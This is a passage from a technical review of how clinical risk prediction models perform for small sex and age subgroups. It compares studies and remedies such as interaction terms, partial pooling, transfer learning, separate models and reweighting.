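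Gauen, Petito and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, studied 161,202 members of a Californian health system who were aged 30 to 39 and had no cardiovascular disease. PREVENT starts at age 30, ten years younger than the earlier American equations. Over ten years, 1,186 of the members (0.7%) had a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or a related event. Gauen and colleagues calculated results separately for four racial and ethnic groups.

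The concordance index was between 0.68 and 0.72, lower than the 0.77 to 0.78 that Wang and colleagues found within the groups they used to test cross-group ranking. One would expect a drop, though, in a sample whose ages span only ten years. Gauen and colleagues did not test an older group from the same health system, so their study cannot show whether PREVENT works worse at 35 than at 65.

In three of the four groups, the average predicted risk was close to the observed risk, from 4% below it to 7% above. The intervals were wide, however, and in each of these groups the data were also compatible with PREVENT underestimating risk by a third. For Black adults, PREVENT clearly underestimated risk, predicting only 54% as many events as occurred. Their observed risk was 1.4%, about twice that of the other groups. The equations do not include race. Gauen and colleagues tried a version that adds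 an index of neighbourhood deprivation, but it improved neither calibration nor discrimination.

The thresholds missed most of the people who went on to have an event:

| Ten-year risk threshold | Share of events missed, by group | Share of flagged people who had an event |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 75% to 86% | 4% to 8% |
| 7.5% | 88% to 97% | 6% to 18% |

Most of this comes from the low risk at these ages rather than from faulty predictions. With an average risk of 0.7%, a person needs more than ten times the average to reach 7.5%, and few people in their thirties have that. The false negative rate was lowest in Black adults at every threshold, even though PREVENT underestimated their risk most, because more of them had high predicted risks. Lowering the threshold would find more cases, but a threshold of 3.5% already gives about 28 false alarms for every true case. PREVENT also estimates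 30-year risk, which suits the decision better if the purpose is to prevent disease in middle age.

Missing tests are a further problem. The health system had about 1.07 million members aged 20 to 39 without earlier cardiovascular disease, and three quarters of them lacked a measurement that PREVENT needs or had one outside its permitted range. Cholesterol and kidney tests were missing most often. Doctors probably test young adults more often when something worries them, so the people in the study may have been less healthy than those it excluded.

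Gauen and colleagues also applied the PREVENT equations to 80,978 people aged 20 to 29, an age group the equations were not meant for. Discrimination was similar overall, but the largest difference in concordance between racial and ethnic groups grew from 0.04 to 0.12, and the thresholds missed at least 87% of events. Refitting the equations to local patients is a common remedy for poor calibration, but the researchers warn that young groups often have too few events for this.

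A shared threshold can also produce a gap between the sexes that depends on age. Among people aged 50 to 59 in the Explorys data who went on to have a heart attack or stroke, the Pooled Cohort Equations with a 7.5% threshold identified a share of the women that was 38 percentage points lower than the share of the men, even though women and men have separate equations. The gap was largest in the middle of the age range, where many men have already crossed the threshold and many women have not. At the youngest and oldest ages, most people of both sexes are on the same side of it.

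### Cohorts in which patients under 65 are the minority

Strokes caused by atrial fibrillation mostly affect older people. *Predicting short-term outcomes in atrial-fibrillation-related stroke using machine learning* (Jeon, Jung and colleagues, 2023) used a Korean registry of 2,307 such patients with a median age of 74. A quarter were 67 or younger, so less than a quarter were under 65. The researchers trained on about 60% of the registry, which means at most about 350 patients under 65. If these patients died as often as the rest (12.7% within three months), at most about 45 of them died, and probably fewer.

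Jeon and colleagues predicted death and serious disability at three months with logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. For disability, the AUROC on the remaining patients was 0.874 for logistic regression and 0.890 for the neural network. Patients under 65 had the lowest area under the precision-recall curve of any subgroup tested. That measure is lower when the outcome is rarer, and younger patients usually recover better, so this is weak evidence of worse predictions. Patients who had already had a stroke had the lowest AUROC.

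The neural network significantly outperformed logistic regression in most subgroups, but not in patients under 65 or in those 75 or over. Flexible models need more data, so a shortage of patients could explain the result in the younger group, but not in the older group, which made up nearly half of the registry. The researchers did not try separate models, reweighting or any other remedy for the younger group.

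Other studies in which younger patients were the minority found that models performed no worse for them. *Supporting long-term condition management* describes a Scottish model that predicts readmission to hospital within 90 days. In its training data, 61.1% of patients were over 65. The model identified the same share of readmissions in both age groups at low thresholds, and a larger share in the younger group at higher thresholds. In *Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Dynamic Monitoring of Disease Prognostic Risk*, a Japanese model of mortality had a concordance index of 0.957 in patients under 65 and 0.864 in those aged 75 and over. The paper calls the differences relatively minor, but the model ranked about 14% of pairs in the wrong order in the older group, compared with about 4% in the younger group.

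Medicare, the US public insurance programme, covers people from the age of 65 and some younger people with disabilities. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* compares a new model of patients' costs with the existing formula. The new model explained 49% of the variation in costs (on a logarithmic scale) among people who qualified through disability and 44% among those who qualified by age, compared with 20% and 15% for the existing formula. A younger minority is therefore not always harder to predict, although this result is for costs and not a clinical outcome.

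### How far rarity explains the differences

If rarity were the main cause, the smallest age groups should have the worst results. A model for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood, provides a useful test because its age groups are the same size. Hu, Lui and colleagues (2023), in *A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock*, divided 1,500 cardiac intensive care patients into quarters by age:

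| Age | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Under 59 | 0.855 ± 0.028 |
| 59 to 69 | 0.801 ± 0.060 |
| 70 to 79 | 0.775 ± 0.035 |
| 80 and over | 0.745 ± 0.039 |

Group imbalance cannot explain this gap. The youngest quarter covers ages 18 to 58 and the oldest only 80 to 89, so the width of the age bands may explain some of it. But age was not among the ten most important predictors in a reduced version of the model, which suggests that this effect is small. Hu and colleagues propose that the gap arises because older patients have more other illnesses, which doctors record in written notes that the model did not use. Chen and colleagues would call this noise, which training on more old patients would not reduce. Hu and colleagues attribute a gap between the sexes (0.756 for women and 0.817 for men) to the smaller number of women, 582 against 918 men, but they did not test that explanation.

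The same pattern appears in larger samples. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.742 for people aged 18 to 39, the smallest group in its validation data with 285,445 people, and 0.607 for those aged 60 and over. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), AUROC fell across the age bands from 0.928 for patients under 40 to 0.868, while the share of positive cases rose from 27% to 60% and the average calibration error grew. Hsieh, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management*, found that their models for emergency patients with chest pain performed worse in older patients and in patients with poor kidney function, but about equally well in men and women. Troponin, one of their main predictors,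 can be raised in old age and kidney disease without a heart attack.

The pattern is not universal. For deaths in hospital after surgery for a hip fracture, *Establishment and validation of an artificial intelligence web application* reports AUROCs of 0.925 at ages 60 to 69, 0.884 at 80 to 89 and 0.928 at 90 and over, so the model did best at both ends of the age range. For readmission to hospital, *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) found almost no difference between four age bands from 18 to 85, with AUROCs of 0.685 to 0.693 and a false negative rate of about 39% in each, although the bands ranged from 9,934 to 17,540 patients. This would be expected if age is a weak predictor of readmission, because splitting patients by age would then remove little information.

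A model can miss a larger share of cases in one age group than in others at the same risk threshold, even when the groups are similar in size. *Early detection of heart failure using in-patient longitudinal electronic health records* divides patients into four age groups of 2,170 to 2,377 people. The AUROC was slightly lower for patients aged 86 and over (0.84) than for the other groups (0.85 to 0.89). At a risk threshold of 50%, however, the model missed 76% of heart failure cases in the oldest group, compared with 57% to 61% in the others.

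Jones and colleagues trained language models to assign diagnostic codes to discharge summaries, and tested whether rarity or another factor explained differences in performance between age groups. Their two smallest groups were patients aged 18 to 29 and those aged 90 and over. The younger group was more than twice as large as the older one, but their best model, Clinical Longformer, had an F1 score (which combines the share of correct codes found with the share of assigned codes that are correct) of 59% for the younger group, 74% for the older group and 71% overall.

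Jones and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the average mix of codes in each of 15 overlapping groups, defined by age, sex, ethnicity or insurance, with the average for all patients. They measured the difference as a cosine distance, which is 0 for identical mixes. The distance was 0.357 for the youngest group and 0.092 for the oldest. Groups farther from the average had lower F1 scores (correlation −0.81), while a group's share of the data did not correlate significantly with its score (0.22). This supports their idea that similarity to the majority matters more than group size. But the youngest patients were almost four times as far from the average as any other group, so the correlation between distance and score depends heavily on them.

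The order of the two age groups also depends on the measure, and it reversed by AUROC in all three models. Jones and colleagues write in their discussion that the oldest group scored highest on everything except accuracy, but their AUROC results contradict this. F1 depends on the base rate. A model that finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of other patients has an F1 of 0.62 if the base rate is 20%, but only 0.29 if it is 5%. Young patients probably have fewer diagnoses for a model to find, so part of their low F1 may come from the lower base rate rather than from worse predictions.

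The same problem affects the best evidence in favour of rarity, which comes from chest X-rays. Rafferty and Rajan compared F1 scores by age in their three collections:

| Collection | Share under 40 | F1, under 40 | Share over 65 | F1, over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 19.1% | 0.436 | 32.3% | 0.557 |
| NIH | 31.8% | 0.622 | 11.9% | 0.470 |
| PadChest | 6.3% | 0.339 | 62.6% | 0.702 |

In both age groups, F1 was higher in the collections where the group was larger. Differences in base rate could explain some of this pattern, because a collection with many old patients may also contain sicker ones. But they cannot explain why, in the NIH images, the network wrongly flagged about 90% of the over-65s who did not have the condition. Over-65s were rarest in that collection, although a shared threshold that suited younger patients could also have caused the error.

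A dataset can include many young patients but few who have the outcome. *Towards Quantification of Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2019) reports that a model for kidney failure had an AUROC above 0.84 in every group except patients under 40. An established equation also did poorly for those patients. Only 102 of the 126,305 men in the data had kidney failure at any age, so there must have been very few cases among young men. An AUROC calculated from so few cases is unreliable, whether it is high or low.

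None of these studies varied only the number of young patients in the training cohort, as Larrazabal and colleagues did with women. Rafferty and Rajan's collections differ in hospitals, labels and base rates as well as age. A direct test would draw equal-sized training cohorts with different shares of patients under 40 from one set of records, and measure calibration and the false negative rate in that group each time.

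## Separate models, interaction terms and data from other patients

When a model predicts badly for a small group, developers can let it predict differently for that group. Using data from other patients makes the group's estimates more stable, but also pulls them towards risks that may not apply to the group. The options in this table range from sharing all data across groups to sharing none. The x's are predictors, and "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man.

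| Option | Log-odds of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Pooled model | a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … |
| Sex as a predictor | a + c × woman + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … |
| Interaction terms | a + c × woman + (b₁ + d₁ × woman)x₁ + (b₂ + d₂ × woman)x₂ + … |
| Partial pooling | the same, with a penalty that keeps c, d₁, d₂ … near zero unless the data on women clearly support larger values |
| Transfer learning | for women: f(x) + α₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where f(x) comes from a model already fitted to other patients |
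| Subgroup-specific model | for women: a′ + b′₁x₁ + b′₂x₂ + …, fitted to women only |

The same equations work for age, with an age band in place of "woman".

### Sex terms and interactions

With 20 predictors, a pooled logistic regression has 21 coefficients. Adding a sex term makes 22, and adding an interaction between sex and every predictor makes 42. If developers fit all 42 without a penalty, the model gives exactly the same predictions as separate models for men and women, because the sex and interaction coefficients can take any value and the men's data no longer influence the women's predictions. A model with interaction terms therefore shares data between the sexes only if developers leave out some of the interactions or penalise them.

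Developers can use earlier medical research to choose which interactions to include. For example, Kok, Suthahar and colleagues (2025) note in *High-dimensional machine learning models for prediction of heart failure* that diabetes and high blood pressure raised the risk of heart failure more in women than in men in the Framingham study.

Sometimes adding a single sex coefficient may be enough. In *Inferring and predicting Fried physical frailty phenotype deficits* (2025), the calibration curves for frailty in old age differed between men and women mostly by a shift, which such a coefficient corrects. The researchers judged this from the curves and did not fit a model with the extra term.

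### How many women a separate estimate needs

In the invented cohort, the pooled model predicts 10.18% for women whose true risk is 13%, an error of 2.82 percentage points. The alternative is to use the rate observed among the women alone, which is right on average but varies from one cohort to the next. With n women, its standard error is:

standard error = √(0.13 × 0.87 / n)

The separate estimate becomes the better one when this falls below 2.82 points, which takes about 142 women:

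| Women in the cohort | Expected to have the outcome | Error of pooled prediction | Error of separate estimate | Error of best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 2.8 points | 4.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 142 | 18 | 2.8 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 600 | 78 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |

This calculation treats the pooled prediction as fixed at 10.18%. In a cohort of 1,000, that prediction would have a sampling error of about 1 point, and allowing for it moves the break-even only to about 135 women. The size of the true difference matters far more. If the pooled prediction were wrong by 1.41 points instead of 2.82, the break-even would be four times as high, at about 570 women. The break-even also rises with the number of predictors, because the model then has to estimate more coefficients from the women's data.

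The last column of the table combines both estimates:

prediction for women = w × separate estimate + (1 − w) × pooled prediction

w = 2.82² / (2.82² + standard error²)

With 60 women, w is 0.30. The mixture performs better than either of its components, but its average prediction is 11.0%, still below the example's 12% treatment threshold.

The formula for w also requires the true difference between the women's risk and the pooled prediction, which is never known in practice. Estimating the difference from the same 60 women makes the weight unreliable. If 6 of them had the outcome, the observed rate would be 10%, the estimated difference would be almost zero, and the women would get the pooled prediction. If 12 had it, w would be 0.78 and the prediction would be about 18%. Twelve or more women would have the outcome in about 8% of such cohorts.

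### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates the weight from many groups instead of one. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of methods that borrow data from outside a clinical trial, sets out the standard version. Each group has a true value θ, and these values vary around a common mean μ with variance ω². The model estimates μ and ω² from all the groups together. A group's own estimate then gets the weight:

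w = ω² / (ω² + standard error²)

If the risks of comparable groups typically differ from the mean by 3 percentage points, the 60 women's own estimate gets a weight of 0.32, while an estimate from 600 women gets 0.83. When the groups' risks are nearly alike, ω² is small and every group's estimate moves close to the mean.

Estimates from small groups vary widely by chance, so the highest and lowest values in a list of separate estimates are often the least reliable. Partial pooling counteracts this tendency to exaggerate differences, which is the reason *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) gives for using it. Statisticians also use partial pooling for treatment effects in subgroups of randomised trials, and *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that regulatory guidance proposes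 it too.

Sex has only two groups, and the single difference between them gives very little information about how much groups generally vary, so the result depends heavily on what researchers assume about ω². Ten age bands provide more information. For sex, researchers can instead partially pool the coefficients, because a model with 50 predictors has 50 differences between men and women from which to estimate a typical size.

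Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization*, applied it to coefficients. They wanted to predict death or unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital, for patients in hundreds of diagnosis groups, many of them tiny. Each group belongs to a broader category, such as diseases of the circulatory system. For every predictor, they split the coefficient into three parts:

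coefficient in a group = common effect + effect of the category + effect of the group

Fitting the model then penalizes every part that is not zero. If the data from a group's patients don't support a separate effect, the group's part shrinks to zero and the model uses the coefficient of the group's category.

Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of penalty in simulations with 40 groups and 60 predictors. The simpler one is proportional to the fourth root of (all patients / patients in the group), so it is heavier for smaller groups. In the invented cohort, where women are 6% of patients, a coefficient specific to women would have twice the penalty of a shared one. This penalty did no better than ordinary penalised regression, and they think it shrank the group effects so heavily that little remained except the common effect.

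The other penalty allows a group effect only where there is also a category effect and a common effect. It had the best average AUROC when groups had 30 or 50 patients each, and the AUROC of the worst-predicted group followed the same pattern. With 200 patients per group, all the penalised regressions performed similarly. The simulated data had the nested structure that the method assumes, which favours it. Narrow age bands within broader ones have this structure, but men and women do not.

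### Transfer learning

In transfer learning, developers first fit a model to a large set of patients and then adapt it to a smaller one. For example, Cao adapted the veterans' kidney model to a new hospital by adding ten trees fitted to Michigan data. The same procedure can adapt a model to an age group.

*Development and Validation of a Personalized Model With Transfer Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared transfer learning with pooled and subgroup-specific models for acute kidney injury. The data covered 76,957 hospital stays at the University of Kansas, 9.4% of which involved kidney injury, and included 1,892 predictors. All the models were logistic regressions. The transfer learning models started from the pooled model's coefficients and were then fitted further on the smaller group's data. The smaller group has too few cases to determine the coefficients of all 1,892 predictors,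 so the fitted model keeps some information from the starting values. With enough data, logistic regression would reach the same coefficients from any starting point.

The researchers also built personalised models. For each new patient, they selected the 10% of training patients who were most similar across all the predictors, with more weight on the predictors that improved the results, and fitted a model to them, again starting from the pooled coefficients. These are the AUROCs for some of the groups they examined:

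| Patients | Stays (with kidney injury) | Pooled | Subgroup-specific | Subgroup-specific with transfer learning | Personalised with transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 16,609 (1,759) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 56 to 65 | 14,437 (1,537) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Over 65, heart bypass or valve surgery | 673 (221) | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Liver transplant | 240 (121) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
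| Knee replacement | 1,398 (57) | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

A separate model for patients over 65 performed worse than the pooled one, even though these patients accounted for more than a fifth of the stays. They had fewer cases of kidney injury than the model had predictors. Transfer learning recovered the loss but did not improve on the pooled model. Only the personalised models outperformed it, perhaps because patients over 65 vary widely and age alone is a poor guide to which of them are alike.

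The surgical groups were much smaller, and a separate model helped two of them considerably. About half of the liver transplant patients developed kidney injury, so the group had many cases for its size, and their risk factors differed from those of other patients. The separate model for knee replacement, which had 57 cases, was barely better than guessing. The improvement for older heart surgery patients is probably due to the surgery rather than their age, since separate models improved the AUROC about as much for heart surgery patients of all ages (from 0.73 to 0.85).

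The personalised models also had a higher overall AUROC than the pooled model (0.78 compared with 0.76). The difference was larger in the 20 diagnosis groups with the most kidney injury (0.79 compared with 0.75), where the personalised models were also better calibrated than the subgroup-specific models. These results come from one hospital. The cohort was 45% women and neither age band in the table was rare, so the study did not test transfer learning for a small sex or age group.

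### Estimating how a small group's risk differs

Transfer learning can improve predictions without showing where a small group's risk actually differs. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2026), in *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance*, developed a method for that question. It starts from this equation:

log-odds in the small group − log-odds in the large group = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

The model for the large group can be of any kind, including boosted trees or a neural network, because only the difference between the groups has to be linear. For example, if x₁ is 1 for patients admitted after a cardiac arrest, α₁ measures how much more or less likely these patients are to die in the small group than similar patients in the large group.

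An earlier method by Maity and others estimated the α's in two steps. It fitted a model to the large group, then held that model fixed and fitted the α's to the small group with a penalty. The penalty pulls the α's towards zero, and any error in the large group's model carries over into the α's. Removing the penalty corrects only the first problem.

Xu and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. It fits the large group's model and makes a first estimate of the α's, as before.
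2. It fits another model that estimates how likely a patient with given predictor values is to belong to the large group.
3. It calculates the gap between predicted risk and actual outcome for patients in both groups, and weights the gaps so that a small mistake in the large group's model affects the two groups equally and in opposite directions. The mistake then cancels out.
4. It removes the part of the chosen predictor that the other predictors explain, and solves for its α.

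They call this property Neyman orthogonality. In simulations with 30,000 patients, of whom 10%, 20% or 40% belonged to the small group, the new estimates were centred on the true value. When the researchers gave the large group's model the wrong form, 92% to 95% of the new method's 95% intervals contained the true value. For the two-step method without a penalty, that share fell from 93% to 77% as the small group grew, because the intervals became narrower while the error from the large group's model remained.

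The researchers then studied deaths in US intensive care units among 37,043 White patients and three much smaller ethnic groups. Of the 522 Asian patients, 49 died. After a cardiac arrest, 11 of 27 Asian patients died, compared with 632 of 2,968 White patients. The two-step method estimated no difference with a penalty and failed to converge without one. The new method gave an α of 1.00 (95% interval 0.05 to 1.95), meaning the odds of death were about 2.7 times as high for Asian patients as for similar White patients. It also estimated higher risks for Native American patients after an overdose and for Hispanic patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

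These results are fragile because two of the three intervals nearly include zero and the groups had between 467 and 943 patients, whereas the smallest group in the simulations had 3,000. Xu and colleagues prove that when the small group is a tiny share of the data, precision depends on the number of patients in that group, so adding White patients would hardly improve it. The method estimates individual differences and does not produce a better prediction model by itself. Researchers could apply the same equation to men and women, or to age bands, for instance to decide which interaction terms a model needs.

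### Separate models for men and women

The most direct comparison of pooled and separate models by sex comes from the Netherlands. Markus, in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, used primary care records and software from OHDSI, an international network for research on health data. One task was to predict dementia within five years in 30,985 people aged 55 to 84, of whom 53.5% were women and 2.3% developed dementia. The other was to predict readmission within 30 days for 44,938 hospital patients, of whom 50.4% were women and 11.0% returned. Markus trained each model on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest:

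| Task and method | Men, pooled | Men, separate | Women, pooled | Women, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, logistic regression | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.837 |
| Dementia, boosted trees | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.828 |
| Readmission, logistic regression | 0.616 | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Readmission, boosted trees | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.628 |

In six of the eight comparisons the separate model had a lower AUROC, and in the other two its AUROC was higher by 0.004 or less. The Brier scores hardly changed. The largest drop in AUROC was for men with dementia, where the separate model had only about 270 cases to train on. About 90 men in the test data developed dementia, so chance could explain even that difference.

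With separate models, the gaps between men and women in false negative and false positive rates were also larger at the same thresholds, especially for dementia. Both outcomes were more common in men, which may account for part of these gaps. But Markus's results give no reason to think that splitting the data by sex improves predictions for either sex when both are well represented and share most of their risk factors.

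A model that estimates a person's age from substances in the blood gave a similar result. In *Mapping metabolic aging and disease-associated acceleration using an interpretable NMR-based clock* (2026), a model trained only on women performed almost identically to one trained on both sexes, and a model trained only on men was slightly more accurate than the pooled one. These models predicted age rather than a clinical outcome, and neither sex was rare in the data here either.

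Kok and colleagues built separate models to predict heart failure within ten years for 266,306 women and 212,061 men in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. There were 2,894 cases among the women and 4,213 among the men. Each model started with more than 400 variables. On held-out participants, conventional survival models and boosted trees both had a concordance index of 0.81 for women and 0.80 for men. The study had no model trained on both sexes for comparison, so it does not show whether separating them improved these figures.

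The models did rely on partly different predictors. Among the most important variables, 21 appeared for both sexes, including age, blood pressure and measures of lung function, while 13 appeared only for men and 20 only for women. Some of these differences may reflect biology. But many of the variables were strongly correlated, and a selection procedure can pick one of two similar variables in one dataset and the other in the next. Two random halves of the men would probably also have produced somewhat different lists. An interaction term in a pooled model would test directly whether a variable matters more for one sex.

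### Models for groups that existing tools leave out

A separate model is easier to justify when a group has predictors that others lack, or when no existing model covers it. Both apply to cardiovascular risk in young women. In May 2026, Grandi, Filion and colleagues published a model in *JACC: Advances* for women aged 15 to 45 who have given birth. According to McGill University's *Pregnancy complications can signal heart disease risk years before traditional screening* (2026), they used the records of more than 260,000 British women, followed for nearly four years after delivery. The predictors include high blood pressure and diabetes in pregnancy, preterm birth, polycystic ovary syndrome, depression, thyroid disorders, contraceptive pill use and social deprivation.

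Cardiovascular disease is rare at these ages, so even a cohort of 260,000 may include few events. If the women had events at the ten-year rate of 0.7% that Gauen and colleagues found among Californians in their thirties, about 700 of them would have had one within four years. Four years is also short for a disease that usually takes decades to develop. Patient Care's *New CVD Risk Model Flags Heart Disease Earlier in Reproductive-Age Women* (2026) reports that the researchers have validated the model only on British data and plan to test it in Canada and the United States.

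That next step matters because earlier models of this kind did not reach it. *The value of pregnancy-related factors in the prediction of cardiovascular disease*, a systematic review, found seven studies that had developed such models and none that had tested one in a new population. Female-only predictors do not by themselves require a separate model, because a pooled model can include diabetes in pregnancy as a variable that is always zero for men and still estimate the effect of smoking from both sexes. A direct comparison is needed to show whether a separate model does better.

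Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A simple machine learning model for the prediction of acute kidney injury*, argue that models for the general population may not be accurate enough for people of 65 and over, since some risk factors for kidney injury after surgery differ with age. They trained a model on 6,753 older patients having operations other than heart surgery, of whom 250 developed kidney injury. Among 3,808 later patients at the same hospital, the AUROC was 0.845 (0.796 to 0.888). They did not fit a model to patients of all ages, so their result does not show that training only on older patients helped. Liu and colleagues made that comparison in the Kansas data and found that training only on older patients lowered the AUROC.

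### Can including sex or age harm a group?

Adding sex or age to a model can improve its predictions on average but make them worse for particular groups, according to *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022). Developers usually assume that it can only help. One of the paper's examples is a logistic regression that screens 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Adding sex and age band reduced the error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4% overall and from 38.1% to 26.8% for women under 30, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The last group had only 49 men, so the increase amounts to one or two more people misclassified, although the paper reports that the effects also appeared in test data.

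A model can misestimate the risk for an age and sex group when it has one term for sex and another for age but none for their combination. Suppose that being young raises the risk of a disease in men, and being female raises it in older people, but young women have a low risk. A model with only the separate terms adds both increases for young women and overestimates their risk.

Choosing between models by their overall error can also leave a group with no benefit. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe two groups with 20 errors each and a choice between two diagnostic tests. One test reduces the errors in the larger group to 5 and leaves the smaller group at 20. The other reduces the errors in the smaller group to 10 and leaves the larger one at 20. Developers who count total errors will choose the first test because it leaves 25 errors instead of 30.

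The researchers looked for harm of this kind in six clinical datasets. They tested whether each group did at least as well with its personalised predictions as with a model that ignored group membership or with the predictions meant for another group. Logistic regression with simple group terms significantly failed for at least one group in four datasets on error rates, and in five on AUROC or calibration. They used a 10% significance level and tested several groups in each dataset, so some of these failures are probably due to chance.

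Separate models for each group were not a reliable solution. In five of the datasets the groups were combinations of sex and age:

| Data | Patients | AUROC, one model with sex and age terms | AUROC, a separate model for each group | Change for the worst-affected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | 0.870 | 0.817 | −0.190 |
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 0.750 | 0.803 | −0.005 |
| Cardiac patients, eICU database | 1,341 | 0.768 | 0.762 | −0.104 |
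| Cardiac patients, MIMIC database | 5,289 | 0.854 | 0.870 | +0.006 |
| Mortality, MIMIC database | 25,366 | 0.848 | 0.880 | +0.011 |

The last column compares the separate models with a model that ignores sex and age. In the two largest datasets, separate models improved the AUROC for every group. In the smallest, dividing 181 patients into four groups left about 36 per group to train a model with 26 predictors. But the total number of patients doesn't reliably predict whether separate models will help. In the sixth dataset, which had 7,797 patients grouped by age and HIV status, separate models reduced the AUROC of one group by 0.246.

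One reply to the objection is that the form of the model is at fault, not the use of sex or age. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that including such attributes makes no group's predictions worse on the training data if the model fits each group as well as a model built for that group alone. In simple cases, a term for every combination of groups can achieve this. It does not guarantee better predictions for new patients. If a group's gain is half as large, the group needs roughly four times as many patients before the gain is likely to hold up.

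They propose checking every group and giving each one the predictions that work best for it, whether from a model without group terms, a model with them or a separate model. They tested this on 2,066 intensive care patients with kidney injury, grouped by sex and race. Adding race and sex to the model significantly increased the error rate for Black men and for men of other races. Giving those men the predictions of the model without group terms removed the harm without affecting anyone else. For Black women, the error rate was 55.5%, and a separate model reduced it by 33 percentage points.

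The weakness of this approach is that the groups most likely to need a different model have the fewest patients to choose it on. The test data had about 410 patients in six groups, and the best of three results in a small group is likely to be partly luck. In the earlier validation sample with 20 cases among 200 women, the AUROC interval was 0.24 wide, far wider than most of the differences between models described above. Developers who choose a model for each group therefore need to test the choice on patients whose data were not used to make it.

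## Reweighting and resampling the training data

Developers can also keep the form of the model and change how much each patient influences it. Reweighting gives every patient a weight, and fitting then minimises the weighted average loss:

weighted loss = Σ (weight × patient's loss) / Σ weight

Resampling changes the training cohort by copying, removing or synthesising patient records. Both reweighting and resampling can target a rare group, a rare outcome, or both, and the choice of target largely determines how the predictions change.

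### Three kinds of weights

With N patients in the training cohort, the usual formulas are:

- **By group size:** N / (number of groups × patients in the group)
- **By outcome class:** N / (2 × patients with the same outcome)
- **By group and outcome together:** P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome), where each P is a share of the cohort

The last formula comes from the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders, who designed it to remove the statistical association between group and outcome. In the invented cohort of 1,000 women and 9,000 men, all with a base rate of 5%, the three formulas give:

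| Patients | Number | Weight by group size | Weight by outcome class | Kamiran and Calders' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with the outcome | 50 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Women without it | 950 | 5 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Men with the outcome | 450 | 0.56 | 10 | 1 |
| Men without it | 8,550 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1 |

In a training set of 9,000 men and 1,000 women, where 5% of each sex have the outcome, group weights give the women the same total weight as the men. Outcome weights give the 500 patients with the outcome the same total weight as the 9,500 without it, but women still have only a tenth of the total. Kamiran and Calders' weights remove any association between sex and outcome. They are all 1 here because men and women have the same base rate, so women again have only a tenth of the total weight.

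Group weights only help if the model has to compromise between the groups. In the earlier example, 6% of patients are women with a risk of 13%, and the men have a risk of 10%. Giving the two groups equal total weight moves the pooled model's prediction from 10.18% to 11.5%, which is still below the treatment threshold of 12%. To lift the prediction above the threshold, each woman would have to count more than 31 times as much as a man, and doctors would then treat all the men too. An unpenalised model with a sex term and every interaction with sex is equivalent to separate models for men and women, so group weights don't change its predictions.

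Unequal weights also make estimates less certain. A weighted average is roughly as precise as an unweighted average over (Σ weight)² / Σ weight² patients. For the group weights in the table, that is 3,600 patients instead of 10,000.

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes weights that vary from patient to patient. Developers build a separate model for each group. In the model for women, every woman has a weight of 1. Each man's weight rises with the estimated probability that someone with his predictor values is a woman, up to a maximum of 1, so the men who most resemble the women count most. This suits groups that differ mainly in their mix of predictor values. If the same values carry different risks, as in the example, including the men still shifts the women's predictions towards the men's risk.

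### Copying, removing and synthesising patients

Random oversampling copies patient records until the cohort has the desired balance. Ten copies of a record have the same effect on the loss as a weight of 10, so copying every woman's record works like group weights, and copying the record of every patient with the outcome works like outcome weights. For several groups, *A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma* proposes sorting the groups for which the model performs poorly by size and making the most copies of records from the smallest group.

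Copying patients from a rare group adds no information about that group. If developers copied each of the 600 women in the example ten times and their software treated the copies as separate people, the 95% interval for the women's risk would be 12.2% to 13.9% instead of the correct 10.5% to 15.9%. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* warns that resampling can make a group look better represented without adding independent patients, and that this can increase overfitting. Developers also have to split the data into training and test sets before copying anyone, or the same patient can end up in both.

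Random undersampling removes patients from the larger group or outcome class. To balance the sexes in the invented cohort, developers would have to discard 8,000 men, about 400 of whom had the outcome. This would make predictions for men less certain and add no information about women.

SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial patients between two real ones:

new patient = A + u × (B − A)

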